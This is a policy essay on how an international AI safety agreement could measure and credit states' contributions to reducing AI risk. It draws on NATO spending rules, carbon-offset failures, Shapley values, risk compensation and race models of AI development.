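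Spain objected to measuring contributions by spending. Its government said it could provide the forces NATO had asked of it for 2.1% of GDP, while NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance believed Spain would need to spend 3.5%. If Spain was right, a spending target penalises an efficient country. Because the target is a share of GDP, a recession also raises a country's percentage even if its spending stays the same.

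US defence figures show that spending can be a poor measure of results. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the US defence budget at 3.22% of GDP, well below the 5% that the president asks of allies. The bill leaves out military construction and nuclear weapons programmes, which other bills fund, so even this comparison depends on which spending is counted. The committee calls its recommendation the largest annual discretionary investment in national defence in US history in real terms, but it also complains that stocks of munitions are too small.

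NATO members still argue over how to count contributions, despite having a written definition, decades of practice and published national budgets. An AI agreement would start with none of these. The part of NATO's design most useful for AI may be the cap on its looser category of spending, which stops a country from making up for weak armed forces by building bridges. An AI agreement could count the British institute's testing as core safety work and put the biosecurity laboratory in a second category, with a cap on the credit it can receive.

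### Counting papers and weighing them against tools

Papers are easy to count, but national shares depend on how the counter treats joint work. Suppose that of 100 safety papers, 40 have only American authors, 20 have only Chinese authors, and 40 each have one American and one British author. If each country gets a full point for every paper it took part in, the United States has 80 points, Britain 40 and China 20, which makes Britain's output twice China's. If co-authors split the point, the United States has 60, and Britain and China have 20 each.

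How the field is defined matters at least as much. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety papers made up about 2% of all AI research. If a broader definition brought in another 1% of AI papers, such as those on software reliability, the world's counted output of safety research would grow by half, and countries strong in that subject would gain most. AI systems can also now draft papers cheaply, so a credit per paper would encourage states to produce a great many of them.

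To combine papers, tools and tests into one total, an assessor needs a weight for each, and the data don't determine those weights. Suppose state A publishes 40 papers and two widely used tools, while state B publishes 10 papers and five such tools. A has contributed more if a tool is worth fewer than ten papers, and B has contributed more if a tool is worth more than ten.

Two existing measures of contributions to global public goods deal with this differently. The Commitment to Development Index, which the Center for Global Development in Washington started in 2003, scores rich countries on policies such as aid, trade, migration, environment, security and technology. Its original method averaged the policy areas with equal weights. Harmful conduct lowers a score, so arms sales to undemocratic governments reduce a country's security score. But because of the averaging, generous aid can offset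 heavy emissions, and the amount of aid needed depends on the scoring scales rather than on any estimate of harm.

The other ledger is Total Official Support for Sustainable Development (TOSSD), an international statistical standard with a separate section for spending on global public goods. It adds up spending without explicit weights, so a dollar of peacekeeping counts as much as a dollar of medical research. This makes the total simpler to check but brings back the problems of counting inputs.

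Either approach might be good enough for a reward such as an extra vote, but neither could support an offset, because they don't measure contributions in units of risk.

### Asking experts

The most direct way to estimate an outcome is to ask people who know the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may revise their answers in the next round. These experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to have catastrophic results within five years, first if organisations carried on as they were and then if they adopted pragmatic safety measures.

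Under business as usual, they put 18 of the 24 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe. With the measures in place, five remained above 10%. The difference is an estimate of what the whole package would achieve, but crediting a country requires a much finer estimate of what its part of the package would achieve.

The estimates are too coarse to measure the size of a state's contribution. For dangerous AI capabilities, the expert panel's average probability was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If a research programme lowered the risk by one point, the change would be too small to detect within that range. The interval also covers only uncertainty about the panel's average, and the whole panel could be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

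The definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, thresholds that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may not be equivalent. A state that prevented a $100 billion loss could therefore earn as much credit as one that prevented a million deaths. If credits depended on a panel's answers, governments would also care a great deal about who sat on it.

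Experience won't correct the estimates quickly. If a contribution halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely without the contribution as with it, so they would be weak evidence that the state had earned its credit.

### Building the estimate from parts

A risk model breaks the estimate into steps that experts can judge separately. For an attack with a biological weapon, these might be how many groups try, how often AI gives them what they lacked, how often they then succeed in making the weapon, how often they release it, and how much harm follows. Multiplying these five numbers gives the expected harm.

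Estimating a risk by multiplying several factors also multiplies their errors. If each of five factors might easily be twice or half the best guess, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5). If all five err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32. The proportional effect of a safeguard is easier to estimate reliably. A safeguard that halves one factor halves the product, whatever the other factors are, so an assessor may know that a tool halves a danger without knowing even roughly how large the danger was.

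Regulators in other industries set limits in terms of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper considers estimates of AI risk far too unreliable to use this way. It recommends that they inform decisions without determining them, and warns that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low figures. A state seeking credit would have a reason to distort two figures, because it gains from a high estimate of the danger before its contribution and a low estimate afterwards. An offset would go directly against the paper's recommendation, because the estimate alone would determine how much danger the state may create.

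### A model of safety research

Gan's model explicitly links safety spending to risk. It follows one frontier developer from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where AI outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months. In the reference case, 50% of that compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

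Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard. With F for capability, which rises from 0 to 1, the hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly hazard from having models of capability F in use, and k(F) is the hazard from each further step in capability. Slower development means more months of the first hazard but doesn't change the second. Adding up the hazard over the period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

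Knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. At 5% the bracket equals 1, and the accumulated knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months compared with what it would otherwise have been. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example what a developer learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

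The model's probabilities are based on judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a worked example in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed and 40% under stricter safety rules. Gan treats the 40% as the risk with a 12-month pause at the start, and fits the productivity of safety research (0.086) to match. The results follow from these judgements, and Gan does not present them as forecasts.

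Suppose a developer does more safety research, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have had during the 18 months. If the developer raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it instead devotes 25.8% to safety until capability reaches 0.3, about two thirds of the way through the 18 months, and 5% after that, customers lose the same amount but the probability falls to 52.1%. A finer-grained schedule, which starts with over a third of compute in safety, lowers it to 51%.

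Early spending does better because knowledge protects against every later hazard, and because customers lose less when there is less compute and the models are weaker. On the model's growth path, the schedule with 25.8% also uses about 5% less safety compute in total than the even one. An assessor who added up compute would therefore give less credit to the programme that removed more risk. The case for starting early could weaken if better models made safety research much more productive, as leading states often argue. In Gan's baseline, that productivity would have to more than triple over the period before it could be right to increase safety compute relative to what customers get.

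The source of the compute also matters. Starting from the even schedule, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more hazard than moving one from customers, because it also slows the frontier and gives knowledge more time to build up. With a tenth of the baseline productivity, moving it from capability research removes less hazard, because the longer exposure to dangerous models outweighs the extra learning.

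### How far one assumption moves a credit

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, calls the productivity of safety research "one number that nobody knows". The next table shows how this uncertainty affects a credit for the even schedule. The second and third rows change the judgement about what a 12-month pause would achieve and refit the model so that the risk at full speed stays at 75%. The last three rows keep the underlying dangers fixed and change productivity directly, with a safety share of 14.5% instead of 14.8%. The final column converts the fall in risk into the logarithmic hazard units used earlier to add up national risks. Differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

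| Assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety research | Fall in percentage points | Fall in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (a pause would cut risk to 40%) | 75.0% | 57.7% | 17.3 | 0.53 |
| A pause would cut risk only to 50% | 75.0% | 62.9% | 12.1 | 0.39 |
| A pause would cut risk to 30% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 23.3 | 0.66 |
| Productivity a quarter of baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 | 0.45 |
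| Productivity half of baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| Productivity one and a half times baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 | 0.35 |

The developer does practically the same thing in every row, yet its credit ranges from 1.2 to 23.3 percentage points. In hazard units, the range is only 0.35 to 0.66. Credit measured this way rises with research productivity in the second and third rows, as one would expect, but it is lowest in the last row because the 5% that the developer was already spending has removed so much danger that less remains for the additional spending to remove.

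The parties must therefore agree on how productive safety research is, what unit to use, and whether new evidence about productivity should change their estimate of the underlying danger. Hazard units are right for an offset when failures are independent, because hazards then add up across countries. But a government may not feel that it owes much credit for a contribution that raised its people's chance of survival from 2.1% to 3.3%.

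The probability that a country causes the *first* catastrophe would be a bad basis for charging states, because one country's figure rises when another reduces its hazard. Suppose two countries each have a hazard of 1 over the period. The global risk is 86.5%, or 43.2% each. If one of them removes its hazard completely, the other's figure rises to 63.2%, although it has done nothing differently, because it now has more time to be first. The measure is still useful for describing risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another of Gan's companion papers, uses it for two rival countries because the two figures add up to the global probability. In one scenario, the paper divides a global risk of 57% into 24% from the leader and 33% from the follower.

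### Discounting credits for uncertainty

Parties that doubt an estimate can credit less than its full value. California does this for forest carbon offsets, where landowners estimate the carbon in a forest from sample plots. California deducts nothing if the sampling error, at 90% confidence, is at most 5% of the estimate. If the error is between 5% and 20%, it deducts the amount by which the error exceeds 5%. If the error is above 20%, the project receives no credits.

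By that standard, the safety research in Gan's model would receive no credit, because changing one judgement about a pause moves the research's value in hazard units up or down by a quarter. Sampling error is also easier to reduce than this kind of uncertainty, because a landowner can measure more trees. A softer rule would credit the low end of a plausible range. If the parties accept the first three rows of the table as the range, the credit is 0.39 instead of 0.53.

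A discount makes most sense for offsets, because overestimating a contribution endangers the state's neighbours, while underestimating it only reduces the state's credit. It also gives states a reason to collect better evidence, for example by paying for independent trials of a tool, since narrowing the range of estimates raises its low end.

A discount also protects against states submitting only the projects they expect to be overvalued, which leads to too much credit even when assessments are accurate on average. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10 units, and the assessor values five of them at 15 and five at 5, so the total is correct. Without a discount, a state that can guess which way the errors will go submits only the first five and receives 75 units for work worth 50.

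If the parties credit only the risk reduction they are 90% sure of, they discourage ambitious research. A project with a 5% chance of removing 40 units of risk and a 95% chance of removing none removes 2 units on average, but it would earn no credit. A routine patch that certainly removes one unit would earn full credit. States would then fund patches and leave ambitious research to others, even though the best single effort matters most in discovering better alignment methods.

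Assessing a whole programme at once reduces this problem. If 100 such projects succeed or fail independently, their average total is 200 units, and the chance that at least two succeed is about 96%. The programme would earn 80 units, while the same projects assessed one by one would earn nothing. But pooling only averages out errors that differ from project to project. If the assessor has misjudged how productive safety research is in general, all 100 estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the total error will grow with the number of projects.

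## Deciding what would have happened anyway and who gets the credit

Even if assessors knew exactly how much risk a testing tool had removed, they would still have to decide whether the tool would have existed if no credit had been offered. They would also have to decide how to split the credit among the government that paid for it, the company that wrote it and the foreign institute that improved it.

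The baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the contribution. Additionality requires that the state would not have made the contribution without the credit. Suppose state A funds a method that removes 5 units of risk, and another laboratory would otherwise have published one that removes 3. Measured from that baseline, A has contributed 2 units. But if A would have funded the method without the credit, its contribution is not additional, even though it still removed 2 more units of risk than the baseline.

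In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) calculate the real reduction from a carbon project as a × (B − P − L). B is the baseline emissions, P is the emissions with the project, and L is any extra emissions the project causes elsewhere. The factor a, from 0 to 1, is how far the project is additional, meaning that it needed the credit to go ahead. For AI, suppose the hazard would have been 20 units, and a safety programme lowers it to 14 but adds 2 units abroad. The net reduction is 4 units. If there is only a one in four chance that the state needed the credit to go ahead, the expected additional reduction is 1 unit.

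### What a state would do for its own sake

A government that uses AI in its tax offices, hospitals and armed forces needs models that work as intended. It also wants to know what foreign models can do, and the country's AI developers lose customers if their products misbehave. These incentives are enough to get a good deal of safety work funded, though less than the world needs. Britain, for example, launched both Inspect and the Alignment Project without any credit from an international agreement.

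The next table gives an invented example. Each programme costs $100 million, and a credit for any of them is worth $30 million to the state.

| Programme | Worth to the state itself | Funded without credit? | Funded with credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for its own armed forces | $250 million | Yes | Yes |
| Research on detecting deception | $140 million | Yes | Yes |
| Open testing software | $110 million | Yes | Yes |
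| Training testers in other countries | $80 million | No | Yes |
| Patching hospital software abroad | $20 million | No | No |

The credit leads to one extra programme, but four programmes earn it, so the parties give $120 million of credit to get $100 million of additional work. A credit of $90 million each for only the last two programmes would cost $180 million and get both done. Additionality is highest for work that benefits the state least, such as help for foreign testers and hospitals.

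Only the state knows what each programme is worth to it, so if it said that the open testing software was worth $90 million, nobody could prove otherwise.

The parties could avoid judging motives by crediting only safety spending above a benchmark, such as 2% of what a state's developers spend on frontier development. If those developers spend $20 billion, the state's first $400 million of safety spending earns no credit. A state that would have spent $600 million anyway still gets credit for $200 million, and one that would have spent nothing may decide that $400 million is too much to pay before the credits start. Using a past year's spending as the baseline would credit increases that are likely to happen anyway as AI becomes more important, and a government that expects a certain year to be the baseline has a reason to postpone its spending until that year is over.

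### The Clean Development Mechanism

The UN has made judgements like these on a large scale. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) they kept out of the air. Richer countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own targets. If a project would have gone ahead anyway, each credit let its buyer emit an extra tonne with no additional cut elsewhere to offset it.

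Cames, Harthan and colleagues studied the scheme for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016). They drew a random sample of 300 registered projects, balanced by region, technology, size and date. They then drew smaller samples of 30 from it to see how developers had applied each of the main tests for additionality. They also analysed the economics of the main project types, which accounted for 85% of the credits that projects could supply from 2013 to 2020.

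Cames and colleagues concluded that 85% of the projects, with 73% of the potential credits, were unlikely to deliver reductions that were additional and not overestimated. Only 2% of the projects, with 7% of the credits, were highly likely to do so. These judgements are about types of project, so they don't mean that exactly 73% of the credits were worthless. IETA (2017), an industry association for emissions trading, replied that the scheme's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings. Cames and colleagues also acknowledge benefits, such as the spread of new technology, but these don't make up for a tonne that a buyer emits by using a credit that represents no additional reduction.

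Wind and hydroelectric projects did badly on additionality because credits brought in little money compared with the cost of a wind farm or dam. The usual test was whether a project would be profitable without credits, but a small change in the assumed electricity price could affect the result more than the credits did. Projects that destroyed industrial waste gases were much more likely to be additional, because a factory gains nothing from destroying these gases unless somebody pays or compels it to.

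The mix of projects also got worse. Projects with no income except from credits made up about two thirds of the portfolio in 2007, but less than a quarter of the potential supply for 2013 to 2020. Meanwhile, officials had simplified the rules to reject fewer good projects, but had done little to keep out bad ones.

### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies that measured the results of 2,346 projects against a credible comparison, such as similar forests without credits or the same factory's earlier output. The projects had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued under the main international and independent schemes. Roughly 16% of the projects' credits represented real reductions, and the other 812 million probably did not.

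| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Credited wind farms looked no less profitable than those built without credits |
| Forest management in the US | 0% | Owners who already cut few trees signed up |
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | Developers overestimated how much people used the new stoves and how much wood they saved |
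| Destroying SF₆, a greenhouse gas | 16.4% | Factories made more of the gas once destroying it paid |
| Preventing deforestation | 24.7% | Baselines assumed too much future deforestation |
| Destroying HFC-23, another greenhouse gas | 68.3% | As with SF₆, but less extreme |

The zeros mean that studies found no statistically significant effect, so there may have been a small one. The overall figure also doesn't apply to every carbon credit, because many types of project had no rigorous studies. But Cames and colleagues, who used project documents and economics, also put wind power in the worst group and HFC-23 projects under the revised rules in the best.

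The American forests show how a reasonable baseline can fail. The scheme often compared each forest with the average for its type and region, so owners whose land was already above the average could collect credits without changing anything. A benchmark for AI safety spending would similarly attract states that already spend more than the benchmark.

In one trial in India, researchers gave efficient cookstoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. About 40% of the households with a new stove kept using the old one as well. Similarly, a developer could install a safety tool and still run some of its models without it.

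Russian factories that earned credits for destroying SF₆ abruptly increased their output of the gas, to as much as 85 times the standard value for such plants, when this would earn them more credits. They did destroy the gas, but the extra gas would not have been produced without the credits. A state could do something similar in AI by letting its developers release a carelessly made product and then claiming credit for a public tool that repairs it.

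### What the Paris Agreement changed

Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement replaces the old mechanism with two systems. Article 6.2 lets countries trade reductions directly, and Article 6.4 sets up a market under UN supervision. UNFCCC's *Application of the requirements of Chapter V.B (Methodologies)*, a standard from the market's supervisors that took effect in October 2024, requires baselines below business as usual. UN Climate Change's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* (2025) gives the example of a baseline that starts 10% lower, and says all baselines must then fall further over time.

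If a factory is estimated to emit 100 tonnes without a project, and the project cuts this to 70, the factory now earns 20 credits instead of 30. This leaves a margin for error, but it may be too small. If the factory would actually have emitted 80 tonnes without the project, it still earns twice as many credits as it should.

The tests for additionality have changed less. A project must go beyond what the law requires, and its technology must not already be widespread. Developers normally have to show that the project would not be profitable without credits. They may instead point to barriers, such as a lack of local institutions, if they explain why a financial analysis is not enough. Cames and colleagues had wanted to abolish this barrier test for individual projects because such claims are subjective and hard to check.

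The new market approved its first credits in February 2026, for a cookstove project in Myanmar. It awarded about 40% fewer than the old rules would have, according to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026). But if the project were typical of the cookstove projects that Probst and colleagues analysed, and the old rules had counted its reductions in the same way, it would still get more than five credits for each tonne of emissions it actually cut. Officials are still working on the rules, and a panel of experts published a draft revision of the baseline standard in July 2026.

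### Which faults carry over to AI

These schemes went wrong even though emissions have a common physical unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and people can measure a chimney's emissions. AI risk has no such unit. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests regulating compute because it is easy to count, but adds that "compute is not harm". Counting chips may help limit frontier development, but it can't measure how much a safety tool has reduced risk.

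AI also lacks the comparison groups that exposed the false carbon credits. Researchers can compare a protected forest with thousands of similar plots, though even then their answers differ. For the same 26 forest projects, one group found that 10.5% of the credits were real and another found 18.5%. Only a few states have frontier developers, and no two of those states are closely matched. Assessors could run trials of a particular tool, but they can't observe what would have happened in a given year without Britain's safety institute.

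States will also know more about their own plans than the assessors do, as the wind farm developers did, so this problem will probably be just as serious when crediting states for reducing AI risk.

Judging what would have happened anyway is in some ways easier for AI than for emissions projects. The Clean Development Mechanism had to process almost 7,700 projects, many of them small. An AI agreement might have only a few dozen large programmes, so its assessors could study each one closely. They could also credit only work that brings its sponsor little benefit apart from the credit, as with the industrial gas projects.

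These errors do the most harm when the credits are offsets. Cames and colleagues make the same point about climate finance, where paying for a project that would have happened anyway raises emissions only if someone uses the result as an offset.

### Double counting

Suppose A's government pays for research, a company in B turns it into software, and developers in C run the software, which lowers their hazard by 3 units. A and B each claim an offset of 3. C's charge also falls by 3, since its developers are now less dangerous. The accounts show a reduction of 9 units, but hazard has fallen by only 3. If A and B then use their offsets to build systems that add 6 units of hazard, the total will be 3 units higher than before the research.

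Climate negotiators dealt with this through "corresponding adjustments". Under UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021), a country that sells a reduction adds it back to its own reported emissions, and the buyer subtracts it. In the Myanmar project, South Korean companies can use the credits authorised for Korea, and Myanmar counts the rest towards its own climate plan.

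The arithmetic would work for AI too. If A received the offset of 3, C's charge would have to rise by 3. But Myanmar receives something for the reductions it gives up, while C would be paying for a danger its developers no longer pose. C's government might object, or quietly discourage its developers from using the tool. The adjustment suits a deal between two governments better than free software that anyone can download. Such accounting is also difficult. Early expert reviews of Article 6 found inconsistent accounts, according to Climate Tracker Caribbean's *Article 6 after COP30*. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch considers the quality standard for direct trades between countries too low (*COP30 attempts to dilute inadequate carbon market rules thwarted*, 2025).

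### Leakage and permanence

Leakage is harm that a project causes outside its own boundary. If A tightens its rules and its hazard falls by 10 units, some of its developers may move their riskiest training runs to a country with looser rules. If those runs posed 6 units of hazard in A but pose 9 abroad, global hazard falls by only 1 unit. Customers can also cause leakage by switching to models from less careful foreign developers. One remedy is to attribute to each state the hazard its companies create anywhere in the world, but companies can also move their headquarters.

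A public AI safety tool can cause leakage through hiring, though it won't drive developers abroad. The UN standard counts it as leakage when a project uses resources that others would have used, and experienced safety researchers are scarce. If a new institute hires 50 of them, 30 from safety jobs elsewhere, the world has gained only 20 safety researchers. The other 30 may do better work in their new jobs, but an assessor should not count them as new.

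Permanence means that a credited benefit lasts. A forest that earned credits can burn down, so schemes set some credits aside as insurance. Probst and colleagues cite a study of 57 forestry projects that had received 26.5% more credits than proper insurance would have allowed.

Safety tools become obsolete, and the risks a state creates may outlast them. Suppose a tool removes 10 units of hazard in its first year and half the previous year's amount in each later year, while an open-weight model from the same state adds 4 units every year. After one year the state is 6 units ahead. After five, the tool has removed about 19 units and the model has added 20. The tool will never remove more than 20 in total, while the model, which nobody can recall, keeps adding hazard. In practice the model's yearly hazard might shrink too, as defences improve or misusers move on to better models, so assessors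 would have to estimate both rates. They could instead let the credit expire unless the tool stays useful, as with tests.

### Dividing joint credit

Several states often contribute to the same result. Suppose state A's research alone would lower risk by 2 points, state B's evaluations alone by 1, and both together by 5, perhaps because developers use the evaluations to decide where to apply the research.

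One natural method credits each state with the difference it makes to the total. Without A, the reduction would have been 1 instead of 5, so A gets 4. Without B, it would have been 2, so B gets 3. The credits add up to 7, more than the reduction of 5, because each state gets full credit for the 2 extra points that neither could have achieved alone.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different method in 1953. If the contributors arrive one at a time, the total rises by some amount when each one arrives, and that amount can depend on the order. Each contributor's credit is its average amount over every possible order of arrival.

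| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B first, then A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

For n contributors, let v(S) be the reduction that a group S would achieve by itself. The Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

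Shapley showed that this is the only method that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The credits add up to the total that everyone achieved together.
- Two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the parties divide the credit for two results separately, each contributor's shares add up to what it would get if they divided both together.

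The Shapley value also works where contributions overlap. Suppose states A and B each publish a method that would remove 5 points of risk alone, and the two together still remove 5. If each state were credited only for what its method adds to the other's, both would get nothing, although risk would be 5 points higher if neither had acted. The Shapley value gives each 2.5.

The main drawback of the Shapley value is the number of groups an assessor has to evaluate. Ten contributors can form 1,023 groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. A computer can reduce the work by averaging over a few thousand random orders in which contributors might join, but somebody still has to estimate what each sampled group would have achieved. Some of those groups never worked together, such as Kenya and Canada without Britain, Japan or the United States. Assessors would need a model of how safety work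 combines, and states would argue about the model instead of the shares.

States could also gain credit by changing who counts as a contributor. If three states are all essential to a reduction of 3 points, each gets 1 point. If one of them persuades the assessors to count its ministry and its institute as separate, essential contributors, there are four shares of 0.75 and that state gets 1.5. The parties would have to agree in advance on who counts as a separate contributor. For example, they would have to decide this for France and the European Union, which are both members of the testing network.

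### Looking back and looking ahead

The Shapley value is a sensible way to divide credit for a past achievement, but it can be a poor guide to the next decision. Suppose A has already published its research, and B is deciding whether to run its evaluations, which would cost the equivalent of 2.5 points. The world would gain 3 points, so B should run them. If B cares only about credit, a Shapley share of 2 would not justify the cost, but credit for all 3 points it adds would.

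When work overlaps, the error is reversed. If A's method already removes 5 points and B's would add nothing, a Shapley share of 2.5 would still give B a reason to duplicate A's work at a cost of 2. Marginal credit, which counts only what B adds to existing work, would correctly give B nothing.

The drawback of marginal credit is that the credits can add up to more than the total reduction in risk. If they are paid out as cash grants, giving 7 points of credit for a reduction of 5 may be acceptable. If they are used as offsets, A and B could add 7 points of risk after removing 5. Scaling the credits down to a total of 5 would leave B with about 2.1, which is again less than its costs.

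The parties could also credit each state with what it added at the time it acted. These amounts always sum to the total, but they depend on the order in which the states act. If A went first, it would get 2 and B would get 3, but if B went first, A would get 4 and B would get 1. Each state would therefore get more credit by waiting for the other to act.

None of these methods tests for additionality, which would require comparing the world with and without the credit. The Shapley value instead compares the world with and without A's research. If A would have done its research anyway and only B responded to the credit, the credit caused 3 points of reduction, all through B. Parties can still give A its 3 points to thank it for contributing, but if they want to change what states do, they should give the credit to B.

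### When a company did the work

Companies do much of the most important safety work. For example, Anthropic created Petri, and OpenAI helped fund the Alignment Project. Should the states where these companies are based get credit for their work?

The best argument for crediting a state with its developers' safety work is consistency. If an agreement charges the United States for the danger from American developers, it seems unfair to ignore the good that the same developers do. But the charge already reflects any improvement in those developers' own models, so only the benefit to other developers and other countries is left to credit.

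The reason to charge a state for its companies is that it can regulate them, but that doesn't mean it deserves credit for whatever they do well. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct generally counts as the state's own only if the state directs, controls or adopts it. Those rules are about wrongdoing, but the same idea seems reasonable for credit. To get credit, a state should have to show what it did and what would have happened otherwise.

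A government that only hosts a company has done too little to earn credit, but one that pays for part of the work should get credit for what its money added. Britain might argue that the Alignment Project attracted OpenAI's money. That would count as a contribution if OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on products, but not if it would have funded similar research itself.

Laws are harder to credit. Under the UN standard, a carbon project gets no credit for doing what the law requires, because the developer would have had to do it anyway. For a state, passing the law may itself be the contribution. If six of ten AI developers would have published their safety tests voluntarily and a new law makes all ten do so, the state has caused four more to publish. Denying it credit would reward governments for not legislating. Cames and colleagues consider this problem unsolvable in carbon crediting,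 where regulators must either credit work that the law already brings about or give governments a reason not to pass the law. An AI agreement can avoid part of the problem by crediting only the state, not the company, but those assigning credit would still have to judge whether the state would have passed the law anyway.

Some companies don't belong clearly to one state. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If the parties counted DeepMind's models against the United States but credited its safety research to Britain, Britain would get credit without any responsibility for the hazard. The parties should use the same rule to assign both hazard and credit, whether that rule is based on territory or ownership.

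The parties could also treat a company as a separate contributor. If a state's money and a company's engineers were both essential to a 3-point reduction, the Shapley value gives each 1.5 points. The state can then claim its 1.5 points, but no state can claim the company's share. Leaving that share unclaimed is the cautious choice, because nobody can use it to justify more dangerous development elsewhere.

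## How credits change what states and developers do

A credit rewards safety work, so it should lead to more of it, but it can also lead to more dangerous development. Developers who feel safer may choose to go faster, and an offset also permits them to do so under the agreement.

Both effects are easier to see if risk is split into two factors:

risk = activity × risk per unit of activity

If a tool makes each training run 20% less dangerous and developers respond by doing 25% more runs, total risk stays the same (0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00). More generally, if a tool removes a share e of the risk per unit of activity, the benefit disappears once activity grows by e/(1 − e), the same break-even point as for capability spillover. Larger reductions are much harder to cancel. If a tool removes 90% of the risk, activity would have to grow to ten times its old level to offset it.

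A full offset can cancel an improvement of any size. A state at its limit that receives credit for removing 10 units of risk elsewhere may add 10 units at home.

### Evidence from the roads

Economists call the voluntary response "risk compensation" or "offsetting behaviour". Sam Peltzman made it famous in 1975 with a study of the safety equipment that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, but Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled virtually all of the benefit. The figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, as expected if better-protected drivers took more risks.

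Later studies have mostly found a smaller response. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that seat belts had reduced total traffic deaths in the United States, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. Anti-lock brakes did worse in a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, where cabs with them had about as many accidents as cabs without them.

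One likely reason for the difference is that a driver can use better brakes to go faster, while a seat belt does nothing until there is a crash. Some AI safety methods are more like brakes. Training with human feedback, for example, makes a model more reliable, which may make its developer comfortable releasing a more capable one. A plan for shutting down a model after an incident is more like a seat belt.

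The road studies may understate the problem for AI, because most drivers aren't racing each other. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a tool that models the trade-off between safety and performance, notes that risk compensation can occur without competition but that competition often makes it worse. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that professional stock-car racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

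### When precautions cost speed

Nobody has run such a study on AI developers, so the evidence comes from formal models. Most of them derive from a model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, introduced in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016).

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

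Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a precaution level of s = μ/(en), or complete precautions (s = 1) if μ/(en) is more than 1. With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, s is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With two teams instead of five, the risk is 50%.

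The paper doesn't consider better safety tools, but its equations imply that their effect depends on the kind of tool. One kind halves how much precautions slow a team, so that the team's score is c − s/2. This has the same effect on the race as doubling μ, and with five teams it lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. Teams take more precautions because each one slows them less.

Suppose a tool removes a share f of the danger that precautions leave, without slowing the teams. The winner's chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − s)(1 − f). Because the tool has already removed some of the danger, each further precaution adds less safety for the same loss of speed, so the teams take fewer of them. The equilibrium chance of success is the larger of μ(1 − f)/(en) and f. If f is larger, the teams take no precautions.

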